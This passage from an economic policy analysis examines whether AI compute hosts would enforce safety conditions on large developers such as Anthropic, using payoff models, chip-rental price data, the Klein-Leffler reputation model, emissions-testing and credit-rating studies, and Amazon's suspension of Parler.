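A threat to leave is more believable if the customer can move its work. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, and its own software assigns work across several suppliers and four families of chips. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Business Insider that such a customer "negotiates very differently" from one that can't switch. But he added that switching is still difficult, especially for training, and that only the largest AI companies can afford it.

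Developers can also reduce their dependence by arranging their own sites and chips. Anthropic is doing so through Anthropic Direct, and OpenAI planned to start using its own chips in 2026. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it went public in November, which gives it more money to spend on alternatives.

Some hosts own shares in their customers. Amazon holds about 9% of Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $90 billion, and a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon $900 million. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $920 million a month, or about $430 million for two weeks. A two-week suspension could therefore cost Amazon more by lowering the value of its stake than through lost payments.

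### What gives a host power

CoreWeave's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" in August, according to its CEO, Michael Intrator (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). In November he said the company could sell everything it had to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*). A developer that lost a large cluster would have had to join those buyers.

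It also couldn't build a replacement quickly. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, told Observer that the main constraint on AI growth was now "electricity and permitted capacity".

CoreWeave had a small test of this power in November 2025, when a building contractor fell behind schedule. Fortune (2025) reported that the affected customer accepted later delivery and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value. Customers may put up with an interruption when they have few alternatives. But a customer may react more angrily if a host deliberately cuts off its machines, because the host would be accusing it of wrongdoing.

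A customer that moves its work during a take-or-pay contract must pay both the old host and the new one, which Anthropic would find hard to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated amount will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic's own customers are much freer to leave. Kahn reports that many can reduce or stop their use with little or no notice.

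An interruption could also cost the developer more than the host. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute, or $1.82 in revenue for each dollar of compute. At that rate, losing two weeks of compute under a contract worth $3.1 billion a month would cost Anthropic about $2.6 billion in sales, while the host would lose about $1.45 billion in rent.

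The $2.6 billion is probably too high, because Anthropic could move its paying users to other hosts and postpone research. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of its compute went to training, research and internal use. According to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025), Anthropic ran some training on Amazon's Rainier cluster in the evening and paused it during the day, when users needed more of the chips. However, stopping a training run for 12 hours costs much less than stopping it for two weeks.

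Hyperscalers have additional leverage over Anthropic because they sell its models. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. An independent host that only rented out machines would not have this leverage.

### When enforcement pays

A host that finds a breach can enforce the condition or ignore the breach. If it cares only about money, it should enforce when:

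chance of exposure × loss from exposure > chance of departure × loss from departure

Exposure means outsiders learn that the host knew about a breach and did nothing. The host might then face lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of other customers. Departure means the customer leaves because the host enforced the condition.

The following illustration uses a fee of $3.1 billion a month with 30 months left, or $93 billion in total. These are roughly the terms of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, but the probabilities in the illustration are invented and don't describe either company's intentions.

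If the host suspends the customer for 14 days and never recovers the rent, it loses about $1.45 billion. If the customer leaves for good, the loss depends on how long the machines stand idle and what the next tenant pays.

| | Strong market | Weak market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time idle | 3 months | 9 months |
| Rent lost while idle | $9.3 billion | $27.9 billion |
| Discount for the new tenant | 10% | 40% |
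| Rent lost through the discount | $8.4 billion over 27 months | $26.0 billion over 21 months |
| Total loss from departure | $17.7 billion | $53.9 billion |

Suppose the customer has a 50% chance of leaving if the host enforces the conditions, and a breach that the host ignores has a 10% chance of being exposed. In the strong market, the host's expected loss from the customer leaving is 0.5 × $17.7 billion, or about $8.8 billion. The host should enforce only if exposure would cost it more than $8.8 billion ÷ 0.1, or about $88 billion. Including the rent lost during the suspension raises this threshold to about $103 billion.

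An exposure loss of $88 billion is nearly as much as all the rent left on the contract. Few scandals cost a company that much. The threshold changes a lot with the probabilities, however:

| Chance of departure | Chance of exposure | Exposure loss needed, strong market | Exposure loss needed, weak market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | $88 billion | $270 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $18 billion | $54 billion |
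| 5% | 10% | $8.8 billion | $27 billion |
| 5% | 50% | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion |

A contract can change both probabilities. If it gave an outside evaluator the right to publish unresolved breaches, exposure would be more likely. Clear rules agreed in advance would probably make the customer less likely to leave, since it would have less reason to feel cheated. The clause proposed earlier would also put the idle machines' rent into a blocked account, so a host that was right to suspend would get its $1.45 billion back.

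The rule fails if either outcome would bankrupt the host. The stock market valued CoreWeave at about $27 billion on 10 November, and its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If exposure and departure would each make the shares worthless, shareholders should avoid whichever is more likely. With a 50% chance of departure and a 10% chance of exposure, they would want the company to ignore the breach, however much damage the breach might do.

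The host also doesn't count the public's losses unless somebody makes it pay for them. If an unsafe model caused $200 billion of damage and the host expected to pay $5 billion, only the $5 billion would affect its decision.

#### How realistic are the assumptions?

The strong-market case may be too pessimistic about re-letting. Oracle said that it had either renewed the contract or found a new customer for all its AI chips with contracts expiring in the quarter to August, at rents 20% higher, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of its results call. If the host in the example could also charge its new tenant 20% more, it would profit from the customer's departure as long as the machines stood idle for less than five months.

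But most of Oracle's chips were at least four years old, so their expiring contracts probably dated from before the shortage. Anthropic's rent is more recent, and according to the German report *Anleger der SpaceX-Aktie besorgt*, Musk said SpaceX rents compute at roughly the current market price, so a new tenant might pay about the same. A tenant that large would also be hard to find, because $3.1 billion a month is about two and a half times CoreWeave's entire revenue.

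The 30 months of rent are not certain either. If the customer already planned to leave in seven months, the strong-market loss would fall to $10.5 billion and the exposure threshold to about $53 billion, so the host would have less reason to please the customer.

Non-cancellable contracts change the result more than any of these adjustments. Amazon, for example, would lose little contracted rent if Anthropic left in protest. By this measure, hyperscalers are better placed to enforce a condition than a neocloud with a 90-day exit clause, but they are less neutral.

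Hosts also face a legal risk. An unjustified suspension might count as a material breach and, if the host didn't correct it, allow Anthropic to leave a contract it otherwise couldn't.

### Why small customers may face the rules first

The more rent a customer pays, the more the host loses if that customer leaves. The host's loss from exposure may not rise with rent, because a small developer's model could cause a scandal as serious as a large developer's.

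In the strong market, losing a customer that pays $1 million a month, also with 30 months left, would cost the host $5.7 million. At the same 50% and 10% probabilities, the host should enforce if exposure would cost it more than $28.5 million. If exposure would cost $1 billion whoever the customer was, the host should enforce against customers paying less than about $35 million a month and ignore breaches by those paying more.

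A host loses the most revenue by suspending its largest customers, but enforcement matters most for those customers because they can train the most capable models. A host could report dozens of suspensions every year without ever applying its rules to a leading developer. Its record would be more informative if it listed suspensions by the customer's share of the host's revenue.

Large customers attract more attention from journalists and regulators, which makes exposure more likely and probably more expensive. This could offset part of the difference in rent, but $3.1 billion is 3,100 times $1 million, so the expected cost of exposure would also have to be 3,100 times higher to offset it completely.

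### Would a dependent customer simply comply?

A developer short of compute has little reason to leave over a condition it can meet in two weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors its customers' demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. A 50% chance that such a developer would leave seems too high. At 5%, the exposure threshold in the strong market falls from $88 billion to $8.8 billion, which is still large but much easier to imagine.

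The argument works well for an evaluation that takes two weeks, but less well for a condition that would delay a new model by six months. In that time, a developer with several hosts could rearrange its work or find enough capacity elsewhere, and it would lose a lot of sales by waiting.

A developer might also comply with the condition, finish its evaluation, and then order its next cluster from another host. The original host would lose no revenue until the contract ended and the customer didn't renew, so it might at first conclude that enforcement had cost it nothing. Since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, the full loss from driving it away might take more than a year to appear.

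Hosts may not want to use their bargaining power for safety either. During a shortage they can use it to demand higher rents, longer contracts or larger prepayments, and their shareholders and lenders would probably prefer all of these. SpaceX's finance chief said that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices, according to IBTimes UK. Returns that fast make it easier for a host to survive losing a customer, but they also increase the revenue it loses each week its compute sits idle.

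The shortage may also end. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for large cloud companies, but thinks compute-focused hosts would be more exposed if supply bottlenecks eased, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). Those hosts depend on expensive borrowing and continued demand. An independent host financed the same way would be least able to enforce its conditions when supply eased, because it would still need customers to cover its debt and developers could more easily leave.

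Investors already react to news about the largest customers. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $70 billion figure that had circulated a few weeks earlier. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Other technology shares also fell, so the report may not explain the whole drop. Still, a host's directors would have to expect a similar reaction if they suspended a customer of that size.

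A customer that depends on the host would probably comply with a short, clear condition during a compute shortage. The host should therefore get its conditions into contracts while compute is scarce, and make them last longer than the shortage.

### Medium-sized customers and joint action by hosts

If the $3.1 billion a month came from ten customers paying $310 million each, losing one in the strong market would cost the host $1.77 billion instead of $17.7 billion. At the original probabilities, the exposure threshold would fall from $88 billion to $8.8 billion. Medium-sized customers would also find it harder to leave, since few can afford to make their work run on four families of chips.

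The benefit would be smaller if the customers acted together. Ten developers that disliked the same rule might all refuse to renew. They might also run short of money at the same time if investors lost interest in AI.

An independent host could limit each customer to, say, 15% of its revenue. The share of CoreWeave's revenue from its largest customer fell from 67% to 30% in a year, so a host can reduce its dependence fairly quickly while it is growing. But leading developers need very large clusters. A host would need total revenue of $3.3 billion a month, about 2.7 times CoreWeave's, to serve a developer that paid $500 million a month and stay within the 15% limit. A smaller host would have to choose between staying independent of its customers and hosting the training runs that matter most.

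Joint action by hosts would help more, because a developer has little to gain by leaving if the next host has the same condition. If joint action cut the chance of departure from 50% to 5%, the exposure threshold for one customer paying $3.1 billion a month would be the same as for each of the ten medium-sized customers.

Each host would still be tempted to accept a customer that the others had suspended, since doing so could bring in $3.1 billion a month. The temptation would be greatest in a weak market, when many hosts had idle machines. Agreements between competitors to refuse a customer also raise questions under competition law. Hosts could start with more modest steps, such as accepting certificates from the same evaluators and asking every new customer whether another host had suspended it. A suspended developer could still move to another host, but it would have to disclose the suspension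 or lie about it.

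## Price competition between hosts

A suspended developer can move only if another host has spare machines and is willing to accept the developer. When compute is plentiful, hosts compete for customers, mainly on price. A host that insists on safety conditions then has to recover the cost of those conditions from customers who could rent the same chips elsewhere without them.

### How price pressure reaches enforcement

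Suppose a host rents out a chip for $3 an hour and has 18 cents left after paying for power, buildings, staff and the chip's loss of value. Monitoring its customers costs 1% of revenue, or 3 cents. Developers also want a 5% discount for signing a contract that lets the host suspend them, or another 15 cents. Together these use up the 18 cents even if the host never suspends anybody, and it still has to pay interest on its loans.

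The 18 cents is based on the 6% operating margin CoreWeave reported for the third quarter of 2026. The other two figures are invented. Monitoring could cost much less than 1%, because a host can count a customer's operations from its billing records. A more thorough system, Cankaya's low-trust verification design, would cost CoreWeave nearly $400 million even at his ideal of 1%, if all of the company's planned $37–39 billion of spending in 2026 went on hardware. CoreWeave expects adjusted operating income of about $1.3 billion for the year.

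Losing customers would probably cost a host more than monitoring them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that violated its usage policy. That is about $1.7–2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement wouldn't eliminate all of this revenue, since some customers would change their behaviour and stay. But a host with a 6% operating margin would have no operating profit left if it lost 6% of its revenue and couldn't cut its costs.

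Debt makes such a loss dangerous, because a host with large loans has to pay interest every quarter however little it earns.

### What a chip-hour has cost since 2023

Hosts usually quote prices per chip per hour. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used in 2023, offers the longest price comparison. It was scarce that year, and hosts advertised it for roughly $4–8 an hour. As supply grew, the price fell to roughly $2–3 at many neoclouds by late 2024. Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100 machines by 44% in June 2025.

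Prices stopped falling in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article using figures from the price tracker Silicon Data, puts the H100 at just under $2 in January and close to $3 in August. Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

| Period | One H100 for one hour | Type of price |
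| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Roughly $4–8 | Advertised by hosts |
| Late 2024 | Roughly $2–3 | Advertised by neoclouds |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | Silicon Data's market figure |
| August 2026 | Close to $3 | Silicon Data's market figure |
| October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius's on-demand price |

Nebius's price isn't directly comparable with the market figures, because on-demand customers pay extra for being able to leave at any time. Large developers negotiate their own prices and rarely publish them.

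Newer chips cost more. Silicon Data's figure for the B200 rose from just under $5 in January to $5.50–5.80 in August, and Nebius raised its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 in October. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by a further 10% before the end of September, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The two increases compound to 37.5%.

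Prices also fell for part of 2026. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses data from another tracker, Ornn, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter. The H200's rent jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter and then rose again. Even a strict host that filled its machines in 2026 would have faced a few months of falling rents.

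Reports of Ornn's data differ on how much rents had risen by October. The Russian article gives 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% and 160%. The Russian article's figures may mix two measures. It gives 9% and 143% as the smallest and largest rises since January, but Asianet Newsable reports that rents were 9–143% above what they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years.

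### Margins and interest

Higher rents have so far added little to CoreWeave's profits. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $8.3 billion and operating income of $14 million, or 17 cents for every $100 of revenue, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). The third quarter was better, with operating income of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, but interest of $846 million led to a net loss of $709 million. CoreWeave expects to pay $1.05–1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter.

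With the same costs, CoreWeave would have needed about 17% more revenue in the third quarter to cover its interest. A 6% fall in its average price would have eliminated its operating income.

Neoclouds often emphasise adjusted EBITDA, a more flattering figure that leaves out interest, tax and the declining value of chips and buildings. CoreWeave's margin by this measure was 62% in the third quarter, and Nebius's was about 41% in the second. The measure is useful for judging whether a host can pay its current bills, but to stay in business a host must also cover the cost of replacing chips as they wear out and become obsolete.

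The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if CoreWeave's shares fall, puts the company's pre-tax return on invested capital at only 2–3%, International Business Times reports. Some of that capital is in sites that aren't yet earning rent. But CoreWeave pays about 7% a year in interest on its debt, so if Chanos is roughly right, it pays more for borrowed money than it earns by investing it.

Older contracts help explain why higher GPU rental prices haven't raised hosts' profits. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) points out that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years now pay less than the market price. Hosts can raise these customers' prices only when the contracts end.

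When the market price rises above what customers pay under old contracts, hosts have a chance to introduce safety conditions at renewal. Suppose a customer pays $2 an hour for an H100 under an old contract and the market price is now $3. The host could offer to renew at $3 without conditions or $2.85 with them. On 10,000 chips running all year, the customer would save about $13 million a year by accepting the conditions, and the host would still earn $0.85 an hour more per chip than under the old contract.

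### A short market and a possible glut

Compute was still scarce in November 2026. Rents for CoreWeave's older chips had risen 30–50% in one quarter, Gulf News reports. In China, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for a server with H100 chips, 18% above the top of the usual range, but couldn't find one, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. The shortage didn't extend to every chip, since rents for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, were still falling.

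The compute shortage is raising developers' costs. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, largely because it bought expensive short-term capacity.

Investors were nevertheless worried about the neoclouds. CoreWeave's shares fell about 42% in the month before its November results, even though rents were rising, and then rose nearly 20% in a day. Rents can be high while lenders are nervous, because existing data centres become more valuable if lenders refuse to finance new ones. Cantor Fitzgerald's Brett Knoblauch made this argument about a possible slowdown in construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026).

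A glut would require supply to grow faster than demand, and much more supply is already on the way. CoreWeave had about 1.7 gigawatts of power in use at the end of September and contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts. If several hosts expand that much and AI companies' revenue falls short of expectations, many machines could be without tenants.

Long contracts would delay a host's losses from falling rents. If a third of its contracts ended each year and market rents fell by 40%, the host would lose about 13% of its revenue in the first year, which is more than twice CoreWeave's operating margin. It would lose more the next year as further contracts ended. The host would badly want new customers, so its sales staff would have a good reason to describe the safety conditions as negotiable.

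Bankruptcies could push prices down further. A company that bought a failed host's chips for half their original price would have much less debt to repay, so it could charge less than the surviving hosts and still make money. An independent host therefore needs enough cash, or little enough debt, to keep its safety conditions through a period of falling rents like 2024 and 2025.

### When a costly promise is worth keeping

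The economists Klein and Leffler (1981) studied a similar problem in ordinary markets in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. A seller promises high quality to buyers who can't check it before they pay. Klein and Leffler assumed that no court would enforce the promise, that the seller's managers cared only about money, and that every buyer would hear about a broken promise and stop buying.

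Even with such well-informed buyers, the seller cheats if it charges only what high quality costs to produce. It earns nothing extra from honest sales, so it has nothing to lose by giving them up. It keeps its promise only if it charges a premium and the premium's value over all future years exceeds the one-time gain from cheating:

yearly premium ÷ discount rate > one-time gain

Suppose a strict host earns an extra $0.5 billion a year because of its reputation. At a discount rate of 10%, which reflects how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar today, the reputation is worth $0.5 billion ÷ 0.1 = $5 billion. If the host could gain $4 billion by ignoring a large customer's breach, enforcing the condition is more profitable. If competition halves those extra earnings, the reputation is worth only $2.5 billion, and ignoring the breach is more profitable.

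The formula assumes that the premium lasts forever and that somebody always notices a broken promise. The result changes quickly without those assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of the reputation at risk | Does it exceed $4 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 billion a year forever, 10% discount rate | $5.0 billion | Yes |
| Premium halved to $0.25 billion | $2.5 billion | No |
| 15% discount rate | $3.3 billion | No |
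| 5% chance each year that the host goes bankrupt | $3.2 billion | No |
| Premium lasts only ten years | $3.1 billion | No |
| 50% chance that nobody notices the leniency | $2.5 billion | No |

At a 10% discount rate, the $0.5 billion annual premium would have to last about 17 years to be worth $4 billion. Most neoclouds haven't existed that long, and the price of AI chips in 2043 is hard to predict. Heavy debt also raises the chance of bankruptcy and the return investors demand, so the hosts with the thinnest margins have the least reason to protect a reputation for strictness.

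A known end date makes the problem worse. Klein and Leffler point out that a seller has no future sales to protect in its last period, so buyers should expect it to cheat then and won't pay a premium. This makes the period before it effectively the last, and so on back to the start. An uncertain end date avoids this. A host that plans to close when its current chips wear out would be less trustworthy than one that keeps buying new chips.

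Spending that a seller can't recover also gives it a reason to keep its promise. An expensive sign with the company's name on it works like a deposit, because it becomes worthless if the company has to leave the business. Most of a host's money is in chips, which are a poor deposit because the host could easily sell them or rent them to somebody else in a market like that of 2026. A better deposit would be money in an account that the host would forfeit if an adjudicator found that it had ignored a breach. In the halved-premium example, a deposit of more than $1.5 billion would make enforcement worthwhile again.

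### Who would pay for strictness?

In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers stay honest because buyers want quality and leave if they find out they were cheated, as a restaurant's customers do when it secretly uses cheaper meat. A developer under inspection may not want strict enforcement. If a host secretly ignores a developer's breaches, that developer has a reason to stay and others may join it, so customers' reactions could make a host less strict. Members of the public benefit most from enforcement but don't pay the host anything, so somebody else has to supply the premium.

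Insurers could offer a developer cheaper cover if it used a strict host. If the developer pays $1.2 billion a year in rent and the strict host charges 5% more, the insurer would have to cut the developer's annual premium by more than $60 million to make the switch worthwhile. Insurers have little claims history to base such a discount on. Their policies also limit payouts, so they would save nothing by preventing losses above the limit.

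Governments buy a lot of software and could favour models that developers train at strict hosts. The US programme FedRAMP already checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them, and cloud companies pay for these checks to win federal business. A similar scheme could let hosts charge more for enforcing safety conditions, without requiring every host to adopt them.

Business customers could also ask for proof that a model's developer met certain conditions, at modest cost to themselves. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of 58 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, a 5% surcharge on all its compute would add about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. But a bank using a model to read contracts mainly wants it to be accurate, private and available. It may prefer a lenient host, since a suspension could interrupt the bank's service.

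The most promising customer for a strict host is probably a developer that wants to prove its restraint. Suppose two developers would both delay a risky training run if each could be sure the other was delaying too. Neither can easily verify the other's promise, so both might pay a host to enforce the delay. A developer could also use a strict host to show regulators and investors that it keeps its commitments. However, the developers most willing to pay would usually be those that need the least supervision, while careless ones would choose another host.

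None of these groups appears to pay hosts for enforcing safety conditions yet. Until one does, a strict host can charge more than its competitors only if a donor covers the difference or it offers an advantage unrelated to safety, such as better service.

### Vehicle-emissions tests in New York

Vehicle owners in New York State have to get their cars' emissions tested, usually by private garages. The owner pays for the test and wants the car to pass, while the public wants the garage to fail polluting cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) measures how competition affects inspectors in this setting.

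The study covered about 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates between facilities with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, controlling for the year, the neighbourhood, and each car's make, model, age and mileage. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't compete on price. They could still attract customers by being lenient, and the repeat business was worth much more than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

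| Group | Change in pass rate for each additional nearby competitor |
| --- | --- |
| All facilities | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars built in 1996–2000, with tests that are easier to manipulate | +0.25 points |
| Cars built from 2001, with stricter tests | About zero |
| Established facilities | +0.07 points |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 points |

Only about 7% of cars failed, so an increase of 0.09 percentage points means that each additional competitor led to a pass for roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect continued up to the fifth or sixth competitor.

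Several comparisons make competition the most likely cause of the leniency. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on test results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. However, competitors weren't assigned to garages at random, so some other difference between busy and quiet areas could still play a part.

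Competition probably wasn't the main cause of cheating either. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed. Removing one competitor would reduce cheating on that scale only slightly.

A compute host faces similar incentives, because the developer it is supposed to restrain is also its customer and can take valuable repeat business elsewhere. The pressure on a host could be stronger in some respects, since a lenient garage broke the law and could lose its licence, while a host that waives its own safety conditions usually breaks no law. But a host can also attract customers by cutting its price, so it doesn't have to be lenient. Moving a training cluster to another host is also much harder than driving to a garage two blocks away.

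The difference between older and newer cars is probably the most useful finding for a host, because competition hardly mattered where the test was difficult to manipulate. If a host sets a limit on the number of operations, with a certificate from an outside evaluator, it can't easily be lenient without leaving evidence. But it could reinterpret a promise to suspend "reckless" developers whenever it needed a customer.

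New garages were stricter than established ones when they had no nearby competitors, but they became lenient much faster as the number of competitors rose. They needed customers to survive, and about 40% of them closed within a year. An independent host would also start without loyal customers and could face the same pressure, so its founders should decide in advance how long they can afford to run it with idle machines.

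### Credit ratings after Fitch's expansion

A company that sells bonds usually pays a credit-rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. The company wants a high rating, but investors need an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s.

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this expansion to study corporate ratings from 1995 to 2006. Fitch grew at different speeds in different industries. For example, its average share of ratings in construction rose from 8% in the first half of the period to 28% in the second, while its share in finance rose only from 30% to 36%. Becker and Milbourn compared the two older agencies' ratings in industries where Fitch had a large share with their ratings in industries where it had a small share.

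The older agencies gave higher ratings where competition was stronger, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one comparison, companies that Standard & Poor's considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it considered safe when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

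Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting, which is Klein and Leffler's argument. Defaults are rare and often come years after the rating, so investors take a long time to notice poor work. A host could likewise ignore breaches for years before one caused visible harm, and even then outsiders might not know that the host had ignored it.

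*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and found that Becker and Milbourn's result depended on how differences between industries were accounted for. Becker and Milbourn had allowed for fixed differences, but an industry can also change over time in ways that affect both Fitch's growth and ratings generally. The evidence that competition inflated ratings is therefore mixed, and the emissions study is a firmer basis for concern about hosts.

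A rating agency sells an opinion, which it can soften slightly without anyone being able to prove it. A host instead decides whether machines keep running, and a contract can make that decision nearly automatic. But the evaluator that certifies a model for the host also sells an opinion, so if developers can choose among several evaluators, the pressure to be lenient could move from the host to the evaluator.

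Even buyers who should want a strict host may not want one. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because companies want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades of bonds they already own. Investors in an AI developer might similarly object to a host that could suspend the developer a month before a share sale.

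### Could competition reward a strict host?

Competition sometimes rewards more demanding sellers. Some people pay more for organic food or a thorough surveyor, and a host could similarly specialise in developers and business customers that value strict conditions. Thanassoulis (2022) supports this possibility with a model in which a market of many small competing companies isn't vulnerable to misconduct if the companies respond to new competitors by serving niches.

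A host that charges more for enforcing safety conditions has to earn enough extra to cover the cost, which is easier for a larger host. Suppose enforcement needs a team that costs $6 million a year, and customers pay a 5% premium on a price of $3 per chip-hour. A host with 10,000 chips in constant use would earn an extra $13 million a year, more than enough to pay for the team, while a host with 1,000 chips would earn only $1.3 million.

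Customers also need to be able to tell a strict host from one that only claims to be strict. Klein and Leffler's argument suggests that customers shouldn't rely on a host's promise if the host charges no more than its rivals, has no other funding and would lose nothing by breaking the promise. Published records of breaches and suspensions would be better evidence than price, especially if an outside auditor checked them.

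A strict host may survive in a niche without doing much for safety overall. If it served 10% of the market, the other 90% could continue as before, including every developer that objected to its conditions. The host would still demonstrate that the conditions work and what they cost, which would make it harder for larger hosts to claim that the conditions are impractical.

### The race to lower standards and a common minimum

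The usual fear is that one host drops its conditions to win a customer, others follow to avoid losing theirs, and eventually no host enforces any conditions. Suppose two equal hosts each earn $200 million a year when neither enforces conditions, and enforcement costs a host $20 million a year. If only one host enforces, it loses customers worth $60 million a year in profit to the other.

| Host A | Host B | A's profit | B's profit |
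| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforces | Enforces | $180 million | $180 million |
| Lenient | Enforces | $260 million | $120 million |
| Enforces | Lenient | $120 million | $260 million |
| Lenient | Lenient | $200 million | $200 million |

Each host earns $80 million a year more by being lenient, whatever the other does. Both also earn more if both are lenient than if both enforce, so they have no financial reason to agree to enforce. An insurer, government or other buyer would have to pay each strict host more than $80 million a year to make enforcement more profitable than leniency.

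The race is less likely during a compute shortage. If the lenient host has no spare machines, customers can't move to it, and the $60 million stays with the strict host. Hosts also have hardly any safety conditions to drop at present, so competition is more likely to stop a host from introducing conditions than to make it abandon them. The danger will be greater if several hosts adopt conditions while compute is scarce and later have idle machines.

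A common minimum standard removes the customers' reason to move, because they would face the same condition at the other host. In the example, the gain from leniency falls from $80 million to the $20 million the host saves on enforcement. A host would then comply if it expected cheating to lead to more than $20 million a year in penalties. The standard also makes it easier for a host to impose slightly stricter conditions than its rivals, since customers compare it with hosts that already have some conditions.

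But this works only if customers can't find a host that secretly ignores the standard. New York's garages all had the same legal requirements, and competition still made them more lenient. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. A standard for hosts would also need inspections, and conditions as hard to manipulate as the tests for newer cars.

Klein and Leffler also considered minimum standards as an alternative to reputation. They warned that a regulator still has to define the required quality precisely enough to enforce it, and may still need sellers to have a premium or deposit they can lose. A minimum standard would also raise costs for customers who don't need it. For example, a university that trains small models on 100 chips gains nothing from a system for approving enormous training runs, so the minimum should probably apply only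 above a compute threshold.

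## Cases in which infrastructure providers cut customers off

A host that cares only about money will probably enforce its conditions against small customers and overlook breaches by large ones, unless a law or the risk of exposure makes that less profitable. Infrastructure companies have had to decide whether to cut customers off several times since 2012, though the disputes were mostly about violent speech, surveillance and sanctions. Their decisions fit the prediction fairly well, with some exceptions.

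### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon's cloud. Amazon said it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January 2021, Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol. On 9 January, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January, and Parler went offline that night.

Parler sued for an order restoring its service, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. But the next clause let Amazon suspend or terminate the service immediately on notice if Parler was in breach, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler didn't deny that some posts broke Amazon's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Parler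 also claimed that Amazon wanted to help Twitter, but the judge found no evidence of this. She refused the order on 21 January, without making a final decision on Parler's claims.

The ruling is encouraging for a host with a clear right to suspend, because the customer stayed offline during the lawsuit. But Amazon had unusually good evidence, since anybody could read Parler's posts. A compute host normally can't see what a customer's model is doing.

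Amazon also risked very little money. Its cloud business had revenue of about $45 billion in 2020, so even a customer paying $10 million a year would have accounted for just 0.02% of that. Apple and Google also acted against Parler, removing its app from their stores in the same few days.

*Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that by the time of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones website, which relied on a Russian-owned service. Parler returned in mid-February, about five weeks after the cut-off, with a small American host. A social network can run on ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, but a developer that lost 100,000 AI chips would have far fewer hosts to choose from.

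### Microsoft and the Israeli military

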